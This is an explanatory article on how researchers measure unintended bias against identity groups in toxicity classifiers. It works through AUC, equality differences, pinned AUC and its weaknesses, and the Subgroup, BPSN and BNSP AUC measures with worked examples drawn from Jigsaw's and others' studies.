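# Measuring whether toxicity classifiers score comments differently when they mention an identity group

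## What is unintended bias in a toxicity classifier, and why does overall accuracy not reveal it?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that takes text, usually a comment under a news article or in a forum, and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The score is an estimate of how likely people are to judge the comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Websites use these scores to moderate more comments than their staff could read. Some classifiers give high scores to harmless comments that merely mention a group, such as gay people or Muslims. Since 2017, researchers have built several measures to detect this fault. The measures differ in what they compare, and a classifier can look sound on one and faulty on another.

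Much of this work developed around one system, Perspective API, a free web service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the problem of bias will remain. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, is trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias towards vulnerable minorities.

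### Scores, thresholds and errors

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw made the training data for Perspective's main model. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. The model therefore estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, which is different from how bad the comment is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection split evenly between toxic and non-toxic text. Hardly any real comment section has that split, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 percent of the comments with that score on a given site are toxic. It is safest to use the scores only to rank comments.

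To act on a score, a site can pick a threshold, the score above which it treats a comment as toxic. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for a commenting system that news sites use, gives 0.8 as the default. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scores above the threshold, the system withholds the comment until a moderator decides. Other sites publish everything below a threshold without human review, or use no threshold and sort the moderators' queue by score. A site could also automatically delete comments that score too high, but Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because the models "make too many errors".

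Those errors come in two kinds. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags as toxic, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. Both depend on the threshold. For example, suppose a classifier scores two toxic comments at 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-toxic comments at 0.7 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.8, it flags only the comment scored 0.9, so the false positive rate is 0 and the false negative rate is 50 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags both toxic comments and one of the non-toxic ones, so the false positive rate is 50 percent and the false negative rate is 0.

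A site that only sorts its queue has no threshold and so no error rates, and a developer who supplies scores to hundreds of sites cannot know which thresholds they will choose. The AUC is popular because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the "area under the curve" that plots the share of toxic comments caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It is more useful to read the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, an interpretation also given in Google's course page *ROC and AUC*. The four comments above form four such pairs. The toxic comment at 0.9 scores higher than both non-toxic ones, while the toxic comment at 0.6 scores higher than the one at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold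 separates the two kinds perfectly, and random scores would give about 0.5.

The AUC also avoids a problem with accuracy, the share of comments a classifier gets right. Accuracy can be high even for a classifier that detects no toxic comments, because such comments are a minority nearly everywhere. In one widely used test set of Wikipedia comments, 9.6 percent are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 90.4 percent of the time.

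### The definition, and what it leaves out

That test set comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw. They had trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, and noticed that early versions gave unreasonably high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". In another example, from Jigsaw's slides, a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. At Coral's default threshold, that score would trigger a warning to whoever posted the comment.

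Dixon and colleagues note that every classifier is intentionally biased, in that its makers want toxic comments to score higher than others. They do not want the score to depend on, say, the gender of the people a comment talks about, and if it does, that bias is unintended. For their experiments, the researchers use a narrower definition, in which a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf", and the researchers listed 51 of them.

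Under this definition, unintended bias is a difference in performance between identity terms, so a classifier that performed equally badly on all of them would have none. The definition leaves open what "performs better" means, and most of the later argument over measures is about what it should mean.

The groups here are the ones a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. The definition covers a straight woman's comment about gay marriage but not a gay man's comment about football. Dixon and colleagues chose this definition partly because developers usually have no demographic information about authors or readers and have to work from the text. As a result, the measurement leaves out some real unfairness. For example, Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. A test built on identity terms would miss this bias against how some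 people write unless the comments also happened to name a group.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias in a classifier from unfairness, which is the harm that an application does to people. Their example is a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. Who loses out depends on how a site uses this same classifier. If the site removes every comment above the threshold, it becomes harder to discuss any subject for which one would naturally use the word, and the people who want to discuss it lose out. If moderators read every comment before publication, highest scores first, comments containing "gay" appear sooner, and the people who did not use the word lose out. If moderators publish a whole batch at once, possibly nobody loses out.

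Measuring a classifier cannot show whether a site treats anyone unfairly, because that depends on how the site uses the scores. The measurement is still worthwhile because many sites may use the same model, and its makers control little beyond the model itself.

### Where the fault comes from

Training data can produce unintended bias even when every label is correct, not only when the labelling is prejudiced. Dixon and colleagues found that the word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments in their Wikipedia data but in only 0.5 percent of comments overall. The table below gives some of their figures for identity terms. The last column is calculated from the other two and the 9.6 percent share of toxic comments in the test set, and is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

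| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | about 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

Training adjusts a model so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. If more than half of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, the model can match most of their labels by raising the score whenever the word appears. To do better, it would have to learn which contexts make the word an insult, and it has too few harmless examples to learn that from. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short harmless sentence containing the word resembles the toxic examples in both length and wording.

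*Pinpointing the Bias*, a case study in Google's teaching material, describes the same problem in Perspective itself. Jigsaw's team had checked the raters' labels for accuracy before users reported the problem. A second audit found that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and that those labels were correct. The Wikipedia counts don't support a claim this strong, since "gay" is the only term in the table for which more than half the comments were labelled toxic. Both can be true, because Perspective was trained on more comments than Jigsaw made public.

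### Why a good AUC can hide it

Google also says the Perspective model had done well on its test data. This should not be surprising, as simple arithmetic with the Wikipedia figures shows.

The general test set of Dixon and colleagues holds 31,866 comments, roughly 3,060 toxic and 28,800 harmless. If "gay" occurs there as often as in the table, about 160 comments contain it, and fewer than 70 of those are harmless. In the worst case, the classifier would score every one of these harmless comments higher than every toxic comment in the set. Any threshold low enough to catch even one toxic comment would then flag all the harmless comments that contain "gay". But these make up only 0.23 percent of all harmless comments, so they appear in only 0.23 percent of the pairs that the AUC counts, and the AUC can drop by at most 0.0023. Accuracy would drop by only about 0.2 percentage points if the classifier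 flagged them all.

In practice, the bias may not lower the AUC at all. The test comments came from the same source as the training comments and have the same imbalance, so the shortcut works on them too. Scoring comments higher when they contain "gay" raises the scores of 3 percent of the toxic comments, which improves the ordering, and 0.23 percent of the harmless ones, which worsens it. A biased classifier can therefore have a higher AUC than an unbiased one.

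Dixon and colleagues trained a baseline model on 127,820 comments, then a corrected model on the same comments plus 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the over-represented identity terms. A control model got 4,620 random additions instead. On the general test set, the average AUC was 0.960 for the baseline, 0.959 for the corrected model and 0.957 for the control, so selecting by this score would have favored the baseline. The corrected model's improvement showed up only on artificial sentences that named every group equally often. On those sentences, the sum of the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 74.13 for the baseline to 52.94 for the corrected model, a drop of 29 percent.

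### Two ways to look for it

An average over all comments can hide bias, so one remedy is to compute performance separately for each group and compare. Most researchers start from a standard called equality of odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed for decisions about people, such as loans. Applied to comments, it requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to each be the same whichever group a comment mentions. Harmless comments about Muslims should be as likely to be flagged as harmless comments about Christians, and toxic comments about either group should be equally likely to be missed.

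A classifier can satisfy equality of odds while flagging different shares of the comments about each group. Demographic parity requires those shares to be equal, which makes it a poor fit here. If 58 percent of the comments that mention one group are toxic and 6 percent of those that mention another are, a classifier could flag equal shares only by making mistakes. A perfect classifier always satisfies equality of odds, which Hardt and colleagues consider one of the condition's main attractions.

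The condition concerns flags, so it can hold at one threshold and fail at another. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn that the choice of threshold can drastically change the result, so they based their measures on the AUC, as Dixon and colleagues had done with an earlier measure, the pinned AUC. All of these are group metrics, which compare performance on sets of labelled comments sorted by the identity each comment mentions. They assume that the labels are reliable, which Borkan and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. They also use only outputs, labels and group membership, and Hardt and colleagues proved that no such test can distinguish two systems that produce identical statistics for different reasons, even when one reason is acceptable and the other is not.

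The other way to measure this bias is to change a single word in a sentence and compare the scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that a baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 98 percent and "Some people are straight" a score of 2 percent. A token-swap test repeats this over many sentences and many pairs of identity terms, and the average change in score is called the counterfactual token fairness gap. The calculation needs no toxicity labels, because it compares the classifier's scores only with each other. However, someone has to decide that the two sentences deserve the same score, which is easy for the pair above and much harder for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight".

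## How did Dixon et al. measure the bias in 2018, and why was pinned AUC abandoned?

A group metric needs many labelled comments, both toxic and harmless, for every group it compares, and datasets of real comments rarely have enough. Going by the published word frequencies, the general Wikipedia test set of Dixon and colleagues contains about 160 comments with the word "gay" but only about ten with "heterosexual". On average, fewer than one of those ten would be toxic, which is too few to estimate a false negative rate. For their 2018 conference paper, the researchers therefore wrote their own test sentences and defined several measures to use on them. The measures based on error rates are still in use, but pinned AUC was abandoned about a year later, when the same team showed that it is unreliable on real data.

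### The template test set

Dixon and colleagues made test sentences from templates, which are phrases with a gap for an identity term. Some were harmless, such as "[Identity] people are just like everyone else", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]". In some toxic templates, the speaker mentions their own identity and then insults the reader. Filling each template with a wide range of identity terms produced about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Their charts show results for 50 terms, so each term has roughly 1,500 sentences.

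Every term appears in the same templates, so if a classifier makes more mistakes on the sentences with "gay" than on those with "Canadian", the difference must come from the term. In real comments, it could also come from the subject, length or tone. Each sentence also takes its label from its template, so nobody has to rate it.

Researchers still build test sets this way. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit of language models that classify hate speech, puts seven groups into each template and measures how far the errors for one group exceed those for the others. It keeps hateful and non-hateful templates separate because errors are misses on hateful templates and false alarms on non-hateful ones.

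Few people write comments like these, so a classifier could learn to handle "I am a [identity] person" and still fail on a long, sarcastic argument about gay marriage. The results can also depend on the exact wording. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) slightly reworded templates for four language-processing tasks while keeping their meaning similar. The measured bias varied a lot between versions and sometimes changed direction. A result from one set of templates is therefore good evidence about how a classifier handles those phrases, but weaker evidence about the classifier in general.

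### Equality differences

The first measures come straight from equality of odds. To get error rates, Dixon and colleagues gave each model the threshold at which its false positive and false negative rates were equal on the general Wikipedia test set. They then computed the false positive rate on all the template sentences (FPR) and on the sentences containing each term *t* (FPR with a subscript *t*), did the same for the false negative rate (FNR), and added up the distances over the set *T* of all terms:

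$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |FPR - FPR_t|$$

$$\text{False negative equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} |FNR - FNR_t|$$

Suppose there are only three terms, each with the same number of harmless sentences. The classifier flags 10 percent of the harmless sentences with "deaf", 10 percent of those with "Muslim" and 40 percent of those with "gay". The overall false positive rate is 20 percent, so the three terms' rates differ from it by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the false positive equality difference is their sum, 0.4. If the classifier satisfied equality of odds, both equality differences would be 0.

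The sum doesn't show which group a classifier treats worst or how high its error rates are. In the example, half of the 0.4 comes from "deaf" and "Muslim", because the errors on "gay" raise the overall rate above theirs. A classifier that flagged 30 percent of the harmless sentences with "deaf", 30 percent of those with "Muslim" and none of those with "gay" would also get 0.4, although it favors the group that the other classifier treats worst. A classifier that flagged 90 percent of the harmless sentences with each term would get 0. The sum also grows with the number of terms, so results for 50 terms and five terms aren't comparable. It is a reasonable way to compare two models on the same test set, as long as the rates for each term are also available.

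Later papers also apply the formulas outside toxicity. *C2PO* (2025) uses them to measure social bias in large language models and adds the two sums into one "total bias". *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) replaces the identity terms with domains of news to check whether a detector makes more mistakes in some domains than in others. Adding the two sums loses even more information, since false alarms and misses usually hurt different people, but *Where Detectors Fail* also reports them separately.

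### Pinned AUC

Equality differences are of little use to a site that only sorts its queue by score. Computing the AUC separately for the comments about each group and comparing the results is an alternative, but it can miss severe bias. Suppose a classifier gives a toxic comment about tall people 0.5 and a harmless one 0.2, and gives a toxic comment about short people 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6. Within each group the toxic comment scores higher, so both AUCs are 1. But the harmless comment about short people scores higher than the toxic comment about tall people. When all four comments are combined, one of the four pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment is therefore in the wrong order, and the AUC is 0.75.

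Dixon and colleagues made the same point with a simulation. They invented scores for comments containing "tall", "average" and "short", then raised the scores of all the "short" comments, both toxic and harmless.

| Measure | tall | average | short | all three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on these comments alone | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Pinned AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | not applicable |

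The separate AUCs are identical, so they don't reveal the shift. The combined AUC is much lower, which shows that something is wrong but not which group is affected. A model that was simply poor would also have a low combined AUC.

Pinned AUC, the last row, was their solution. To compute it for a term, one takes a sample of the comments containing the term and an equally large sample of the whole test set, merges the two, and calculates an ordinary AUC on the result. If *D* is the whole test set, *D* with a subscript *t* is the part that contains the term, and *s* stands for drawing a sample, then:

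$$pD_t = s(D_t) + s(D), \qquad |s(D_t)| = |s(D)|$$

$$\text{pinned AUC}_t = AUC(pD_t)$$

The second sample "pins" the subgroup to the rest of the data, so a classifier has to rank toxic comments above harmless ones across groups as well as within them. In the simulation, "short" has the lowest pinned AUC, so the measure identifies the right group without a threshold.

It does so only faintly, though. The scores for "short" differ greatly from those for the other terms, yet its pinned AUC is only 0.05 lower. The pinned AUCs for "tall" and "average" have also fallen from 0.93 to 0.84, because the sample of the whole test set contains comments about short people. A pinned AUC of 0.84 therefore means little unless it is compared with the values for other terms.

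Dixon et al. combined the results for all the terms into one number, the pinned AUC equality difference. It is the sum of the absolute differences between each term's pinned AUC and the AUC on all the sentences together. In the simulation, the combined AUC and the pinned AUC for "short" are both 0.79, so "short" contributes nothing, and the whole sum of 0.10 comes from "tall" and "average". The total does indicate that the groups differ, but someone using the largest contributions to identify the affected group would pick the wrong ones.

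### The mitigation experiment

Dixon and colleagues used these measures to compare their baseline, corrected and control models. To train the corrected model, they added harmless Wikipedia passages containing terms that were over-represented in toxic comments. They added enough for each term to lower the toxic share of texts containing it to that of the whole training set. They balanced short, medium and long texts separately because the model was sensitive to length. Raters checked only 1,000 of the added passages and judged 99.5 percent of them harmless.

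The researchers included the control model, with its random passages, to rule out the possibility that any harmless Wikipedia text would have the same effect. They trained each of the three models ten times because training a neural network involves chance.

| Measure on the template sentences | Baseline | Corrected | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on all sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
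| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Pinned AUC equality difference | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

The equality differences are too large to describe a single model. No term's error rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 1, so a sum over 50 terms cannot exceed 50, and 74.13 is impossible. The true limit is lower. Each term has about the same number of harmless sentences, so the overall rate is the average of the terms' rates, and the distances of 50 such rates from their average cannot add up to more than 25. Even the false negative figures exceed 25.

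The most likely explanation is that each figure is a sum across all ten training runs. The paper does not say this, but the team's demonstration code supports the inference. In *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) group several training runs of one model into a "family" and print one equality difference per family.

If the inference is right, dividing by ten runs and 50 terms gives the average gap between a term's value and the overall value. For false positive rates, this gap fell from about 15 percentage points in the baseline to about 11 in the corrected model. For false negative rates, it fell from about 7 points to 6, and for pinned AUC from about 0.013 to 0.008. The correction reduced the unevenness but left most of it in place.

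The control model did slightly worse than the baseline on every row, so additional text doesn't help unless it contains the right words. The table has no margins of error, but the small gaps between baseline and control give a rough idea of how much chance contributes. The corrected model's gain in AUC is hardly larger than that gap, but its improvements on the three equality differences are several times larger. The drop in the false negative figure is also reassuring, because a model that has seen hundreds of harmless passages about gay people might have learned to ignore the word "gay" even in insults, and missed more of them. The researchers saw no such increase in the variation between terms.

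The demonstration code covers three runs per model and squares each distance before adding. The corrected model again has the lowest figure, at 0.016 against 0.036 for the baseline, but the control's figure is now about twice the baseline's, at 0.076. Three runs are not many, and squaring gives a few extreme values much more weight. The size of the control's disadvantage therefore depends on the formula, though the corrected model does best with either one.

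All these figures cover only the terms on the researchers' list, and a correction could move the bias to words that nobody tests. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, found such a shift with another method, which replaces sensitive words in the training data with more general ones, such as "Muslim" with "being". They measured how far the score for a word on its own departs from an acceptable level. The average departure fell from 0.027 to 0 for the original words but rose from 0.002 to 0.016 for the replacements. The 2018 correction added harmless passages rather than replacing words, so it may not have had the same side effect, but a test limited to the listed terms could not have detected it.

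### Four AUCs in one

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, took their own measure apart. Their argument starts from the reading of the AUC as a share of correctly ordered pairs, each pair made of one toxic and one harmless comment. In the merged sample behind a pinned AUC, the toxic comment can come from the subgroup or from the background, and so can the harmless one. That makes four kinds of pairs, and each kind has an AUC of its own:

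- Both comments come from the background.
- Both comments come from the subgroup, which gives the Subgroup AUC.
- The toxic comment comes from the subgroup and the harmless one from the background, which gives the BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive").
- The toxic comment comes from the background and the harmless one from the subgroup, which gives the BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative").

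Pinned AUC is the average of the four, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. Write *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ for the numbers of toxic and harmless comments from the subgroup, and *B*⁺ and *B*⁻ for those from the background. The total number of pairs is *N* = (*S*⁺ + *B*⁺)(*S*⁻ + *B*⁻), and:

$$\text{pinned AUC} = \frac{B^+B^-}{N}\,AUC_{\text{background}} + \frac{S^+S^-}{N}\,AUC_{\text{subgroup}} + \frac{S^+B^-}{N}\,AUC_{\text{BNSP}} + \frac{B^+S^-}{N}\,AUC_{\text{BPSN}}$$

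(Strictly, the "background" here is a sample of the whole test set, so it includes a few subgroup comments. On the template sentences, that is about one in 50.)

The scores determine the four AUCs, but the weights depend only on how many toxic and harmless comments are in the test set. Changing the mix of comments therefore changes the pinned AUC even if the classifier's scores stay the same.

Suppose a classifier scores harmless comments about one group too high, so that its BPSN AUC is 0.6, while the other three AUCs are a perfect 1. The merged sample has 300 comments from the subgroup and 300 from the background, and half of the background comments are toxic. Only the share of subgroup comments that are toxic varies.

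| Toxic and harmless comments in the subgroup | BPSN pairs | All pairs | Weight of the BPSN AUC | Pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 (50% toxic) | 22,500 | 90,000 | 25% | 0.90 |
| 200 and 100 (67% toxic) | 15,000 | 87,500 | 17% | 0.93 |
| 100 and 200 (33% toxic) | 30,000 | 87,500 | 34% | 0.86 |

In the first row, the BPSN AUC is 0.4 below perfect and has a weight of one quarter, so the pinned AUC is 0.1 below perfect. The more harmless comments the subgroup contains, the more pairs can be in the wrong order and the worse the classifier looks.

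This error tends to hide bias for the terms most prone to it, because those terms are common in toxic comments and a real test set contains few harmless examples of them. In the Wikipedia data, about 9.6 percent of all comments are toxic, compared with roughly 58 percent of those containing "gay" and 6 percent of those containing "heterosexual". If the BPSN AUC were 0.6 for both words and the other AUCs were 1, the pinned AUC would be about 0.98 for "gay" and about 0.88 for "heterosexual". Someone comparing the two scores would conclude that the classifier was nearly perfect on comments containing "gay" but had a problem with those containing "heterosexual", even though it treated both words the same way.

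### The test on "gay"

Borkan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Perspective's first toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, which had a known bias around words like "gay", and on TOXICITY@6, a later version trained to reduce that bias. On the original template sentences, where each term has as many toxic as harmless examples, the pinned AUC for "gay" was 0.87 for TOXICITY@1 and 0.96 for TOXICITY@6. The researchers then deleted a random half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" and left the other terms' sentences unchanged. This reduced the number of sentences containing "gay" from 1,514 to 1,136, about two thirds of them toxic. They averaged the results over 100 such random deletions.

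After the researchers deleted some of the test sentences containing "gay", the pinned AUC of TOXICITY@1 for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model and its scores for the remaining sentences had not changed. The pinned AUC for "homosexual", whose sentences they left alone, stayed at 0.85. The model had looked about equally biased on the two words, but now it looked much less biased on "gay", and about as biased on it as on "lesbian". The pinned AUC of TOXICITY@6 for "gay" rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, so the measured improvement from TOXICITY@1 to TOXICITY@6 shrank from 0.09 to 0.06. A developer using the altered test set would have underestimated both the original bias and how much the correction reduced it.

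These numbers match the formula well. Suppose the entire 0.13 shortfall of TOXICITY@1 on "gay" came from BPSN pairs. The deletion cuts their weight from 25 to about 17 percent, as in the table above, so the shortfall should drop to about 0.09 and the pinned AUC should rise to 0.91. The same calculation for TOXICITY@6 gives 0.97. Other pairs probably contributed to the shortfall, but the change in weights is enough to explain the result. The same assumption would also put the BPSN AUC of TOXICITY@1 at about 0.48, which is much worse than its pinned AUC of 0.87 suggests. It would mean that a harmless sentence with "gay" was about as likely as not to score higher than a toxic sentence about someone else.

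### Why balancing the data was not enough

Pinned AUC could still be used if every group in the test set had the same share of toxic comments. The template sentences meet this condition, which is why Borkan and colleagues accept the 2018 results. Real comments make it very hard to meet. Balancing "gay" against "heterosexual" in the Wikipedia test set would require toxic comments containing "heterosexual", and there are hardly any. Discarding comments until the shares match would leave almost nothing to measure.

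Balancing the data would also not let a developer identify the problem from the pinned AUC. In a balanced set all four AUCs have the same weight, so if either the BPSN AUC or the BNSP AUC is 0.6 and the other three AUCs are perfect, the pinned AUC is 0.90. But a low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments about the group score too high, while a low BNSP AUC means that toxic comments about it score too low, and a site would deal with these in opposite ways. The developer also couldn't tell how severe the problem is, because a pinned AUC of 0.90 on balanced data is compatible with any BPSN AUC from 0.6 to 1, depending on the other three.

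*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) treats a more general version of this problem, in which one AUC combines several kinds of negative examples. Knowing the proportions is not enough to recover the separate AUCs from a single combined figure. That requires combined figures from at least as many different mixtures as there are kinds, with the scores within each kind held fixed, so it is much easier to measure each kind directly. In some of the paper's tests, the combined AUC was between 0.49 and 0.58, about what random scores would give, while the AUCs measured directly on the separate kinds were between 0.94 and 0.99.

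A single number per group is still convenient, and in 2026 Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed one related to pinned AUC in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. Their "group-level AUC", for models that predict heart disease, uses every pair of a patient who fell ill and a patient who did not, provided at least one of them belongs to the group. This improves on pinned AUC by leaving out pairs with nobody from the group, but it still averages the other three kinds of pair.

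For patients with public insurance, the AUC within the group was 0.676 and the group-level AUC was 0.825. These patients made up 13 percent of the test set. If they fell ill as often as everyone else, only about 7 percent of the pairs in the group-level AUC would compare two publicly insured patients, so the model's poor ranking within the group could barely affect it. If their rate of illness differed, the weights would shift, as they do in pinned AUC.

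Borkan and colleagues recommended reporting the component AUCs separately. Each compares one kind of toxic comment with one kind of harmless comment, so deleting a random half of the harmless "gay" sentences makes the estimate noisier but does not systematically raise or lower it. The slides from Conversation AI's 2019 presentation of its work on bias covered Subgroup AUC and the comparisons between subgroup and background, but left out pinned AUC.

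## What do Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC each measure, and what do they miss?

Pinned AUC combined several comparisons into one number, so Borkan and colleagues proposed five separate measures for each identity. Three are AUCs, which compare toxic comments with non-toxic ones, and two are average equality gaps (AEGs), which compare comments with the same label. All five depend only on which of two comments scores higher, so the imbalances that distorted pinned AUC don't affect them. But they also don't reflect how far apart the scores are or where a site sets its threshold.

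### Four sets of comments

The measures for an identity require splitting the test set by label and by whether a comment mentions that identity. Comments that mention it form the subgroup, and all others, including comments about other groups, form the background. The code in Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019) also puts comments that nobody labelled for identity in the background, so a few background comments may mention the identity.

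Suppose a classifier gives 13 comments these scores:

| | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Subgroup | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.95 |

A threshold of 0.5 perfectly separates toxic from non-toxic comments in the background data, and a threshold of 0.8 does the same for the subgroup. No single threshold works for both, because comments that mention the identity score higher.

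All five measures come from the same count. Take two sets of comments, *P* and *Q*, and compare every comment in *P* with every comment in *Q*. Each pair counts 1 if the comment from *P* scores higher, one half if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call the total the Mann-Whitney *U*. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives the probability that a random comment from *P* outscores a random comment from *Q*, with ties counting half:

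$$A(P,Q) = \frac{U(P,Q)}{|P|\,|Q|}$$

Let *B* and *S* now stand for the sets of background and subgroup comments, with a plus for toxic and a minus for non-toxic. The measures are:

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = A(S^+, S^-)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = A(B^+, S^-) \qquad \text{BNSP AUC} = A(S^+, B^-)$$

$$\text{Negative AEG} = A(S^-, B^-) - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{Positive AEG} = A(S^+, B^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

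In the example, they come out as follows:

| Measure | Pairs in which the first set scores higher | Value | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| BPSN AUC | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 1 |
| BNSP AUC | 8 of 8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Negative AEG | 12 of 12 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Positive AEG | 7 of 8 | 0.375 | 0 |

For the BPSN AUC, the toxic background comment at 0.6 scores higher than only one harmless subgroup comment, the one at 0.55. The toxic background comment at 0.7 scores higher than two harmless subgroup comments, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 each score higher than all three, so the toxic comment scores higher in nine pairs.

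The four sets can be paired in six ways, and the table omits only the ordinary AUC on the background, which is 1.0 here. That AUC is a useful baseline because unintended bias is a difference in performance. A BPSN AUC of 0.85 is suspicious if the background AUC is 0.97, but if the background AUC is also 0.85, the classifier may be mediocre everywhere.

### The errors behind a low AUC

A low Subgroup AUC means that, among comments that mention the identity, the classifier does a poor job of separating toxic comments from harmless ones. It will make mistakes on these comments at any threshold, so giving the group its own threshold would not help.

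The other two AUCs compare the subgroup with everyone else. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) describes a low BPSN AUC as confusion between harmless comments that mention the identity and hateful ones that do not. Borkan and colleagues expect a low BPSN AUC to produce false positives in the subgroup at many thresholds. A low BNSP AUC means that toxic comments that mention the identity often score lower than harmless comments that do not, so false negatives in the subgroup are likely.

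These predictions hold at many thresholds but not all, because which comment in a wrongly ordered pair is misclassified depends on the threshold. In the example, the harmless subgroup comment scores 0.75 and the toxic background comment scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, so only the harmless comment is misclassified. A threshold of 0.8 flags neither, so only the toxic comment is misclassified. A threshold of 0.7 flags only the harmless comment, so both are misclassified.

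In the whole example, the BPSN AUC is also 0.75 at either threshold, though the errors differ. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every harmless subgroup comment and no harmless background comment, so people who mention the group are treated worse. At 0.8, it flags no harmless comments and catches both toxic subgroup comments, but it misses three of the four toxic background comments, so the site fails to catch most abuse that doesn't mention the group.

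Subgroup AUC alone would not reveal any of this, and it misses similar problems in real data on other subjects. In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) independently defined a cross-group AUC called xAUC. With two groups, it makes the same comparisons as BPSN and BNSP AUC. They trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to give higher scores to people who would not reoffend. The AUC within each group was similar, at 0.737 for black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so the model looked slightly better for black defendants. Yet a black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white defendant who reoffended violently in only 60.4 percent of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3 percent. The standard errors were about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap.

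With only two groups, as in this example, one group's BPSN AUC is the other's BNSP AUC. If the harmless comments about short people score higher than the toxic ones about tall people, the measures indicate a problem with false positives for "short" and with false negatives for "tall", although both results come from the same pairs of comments.

Averaging over groups can erase the direction of the bias. Attanasio and colleagues tested hate speech classifiers on template sentences and reported each AUC averaged over all identity terms. For an ordinary BERT model, a widely used language model that they had trained to detect misogyny, the average BPSN AUC and the average BNSP AUC were both 66.62 percent. The match is not a coincidence. If each sentence contains one term, and all terms have the same number of toxic sentences and the same number of harmless ones, then both averages compare the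 same pairs, each toxic sentence with one term against each harmless sentence with another. The two averages must then be equal, even if the BPSN and BNSP AUCs for individual terms are very different.

### Average equality gaps

An AUC should be high, because toxic comments should outscore harmless ones. The AEGs compare comments with the same label, and there is no reason for harmless comments about one group to outscore harmless comments about anything else. Ideally, a subgroup comment would outscore a background comment with the same label half the time, which gives an AEG of 0. At 0.5, every subgroup comment outscores every background comment with that label, and at -0.5, every subgroup comment scores lower.

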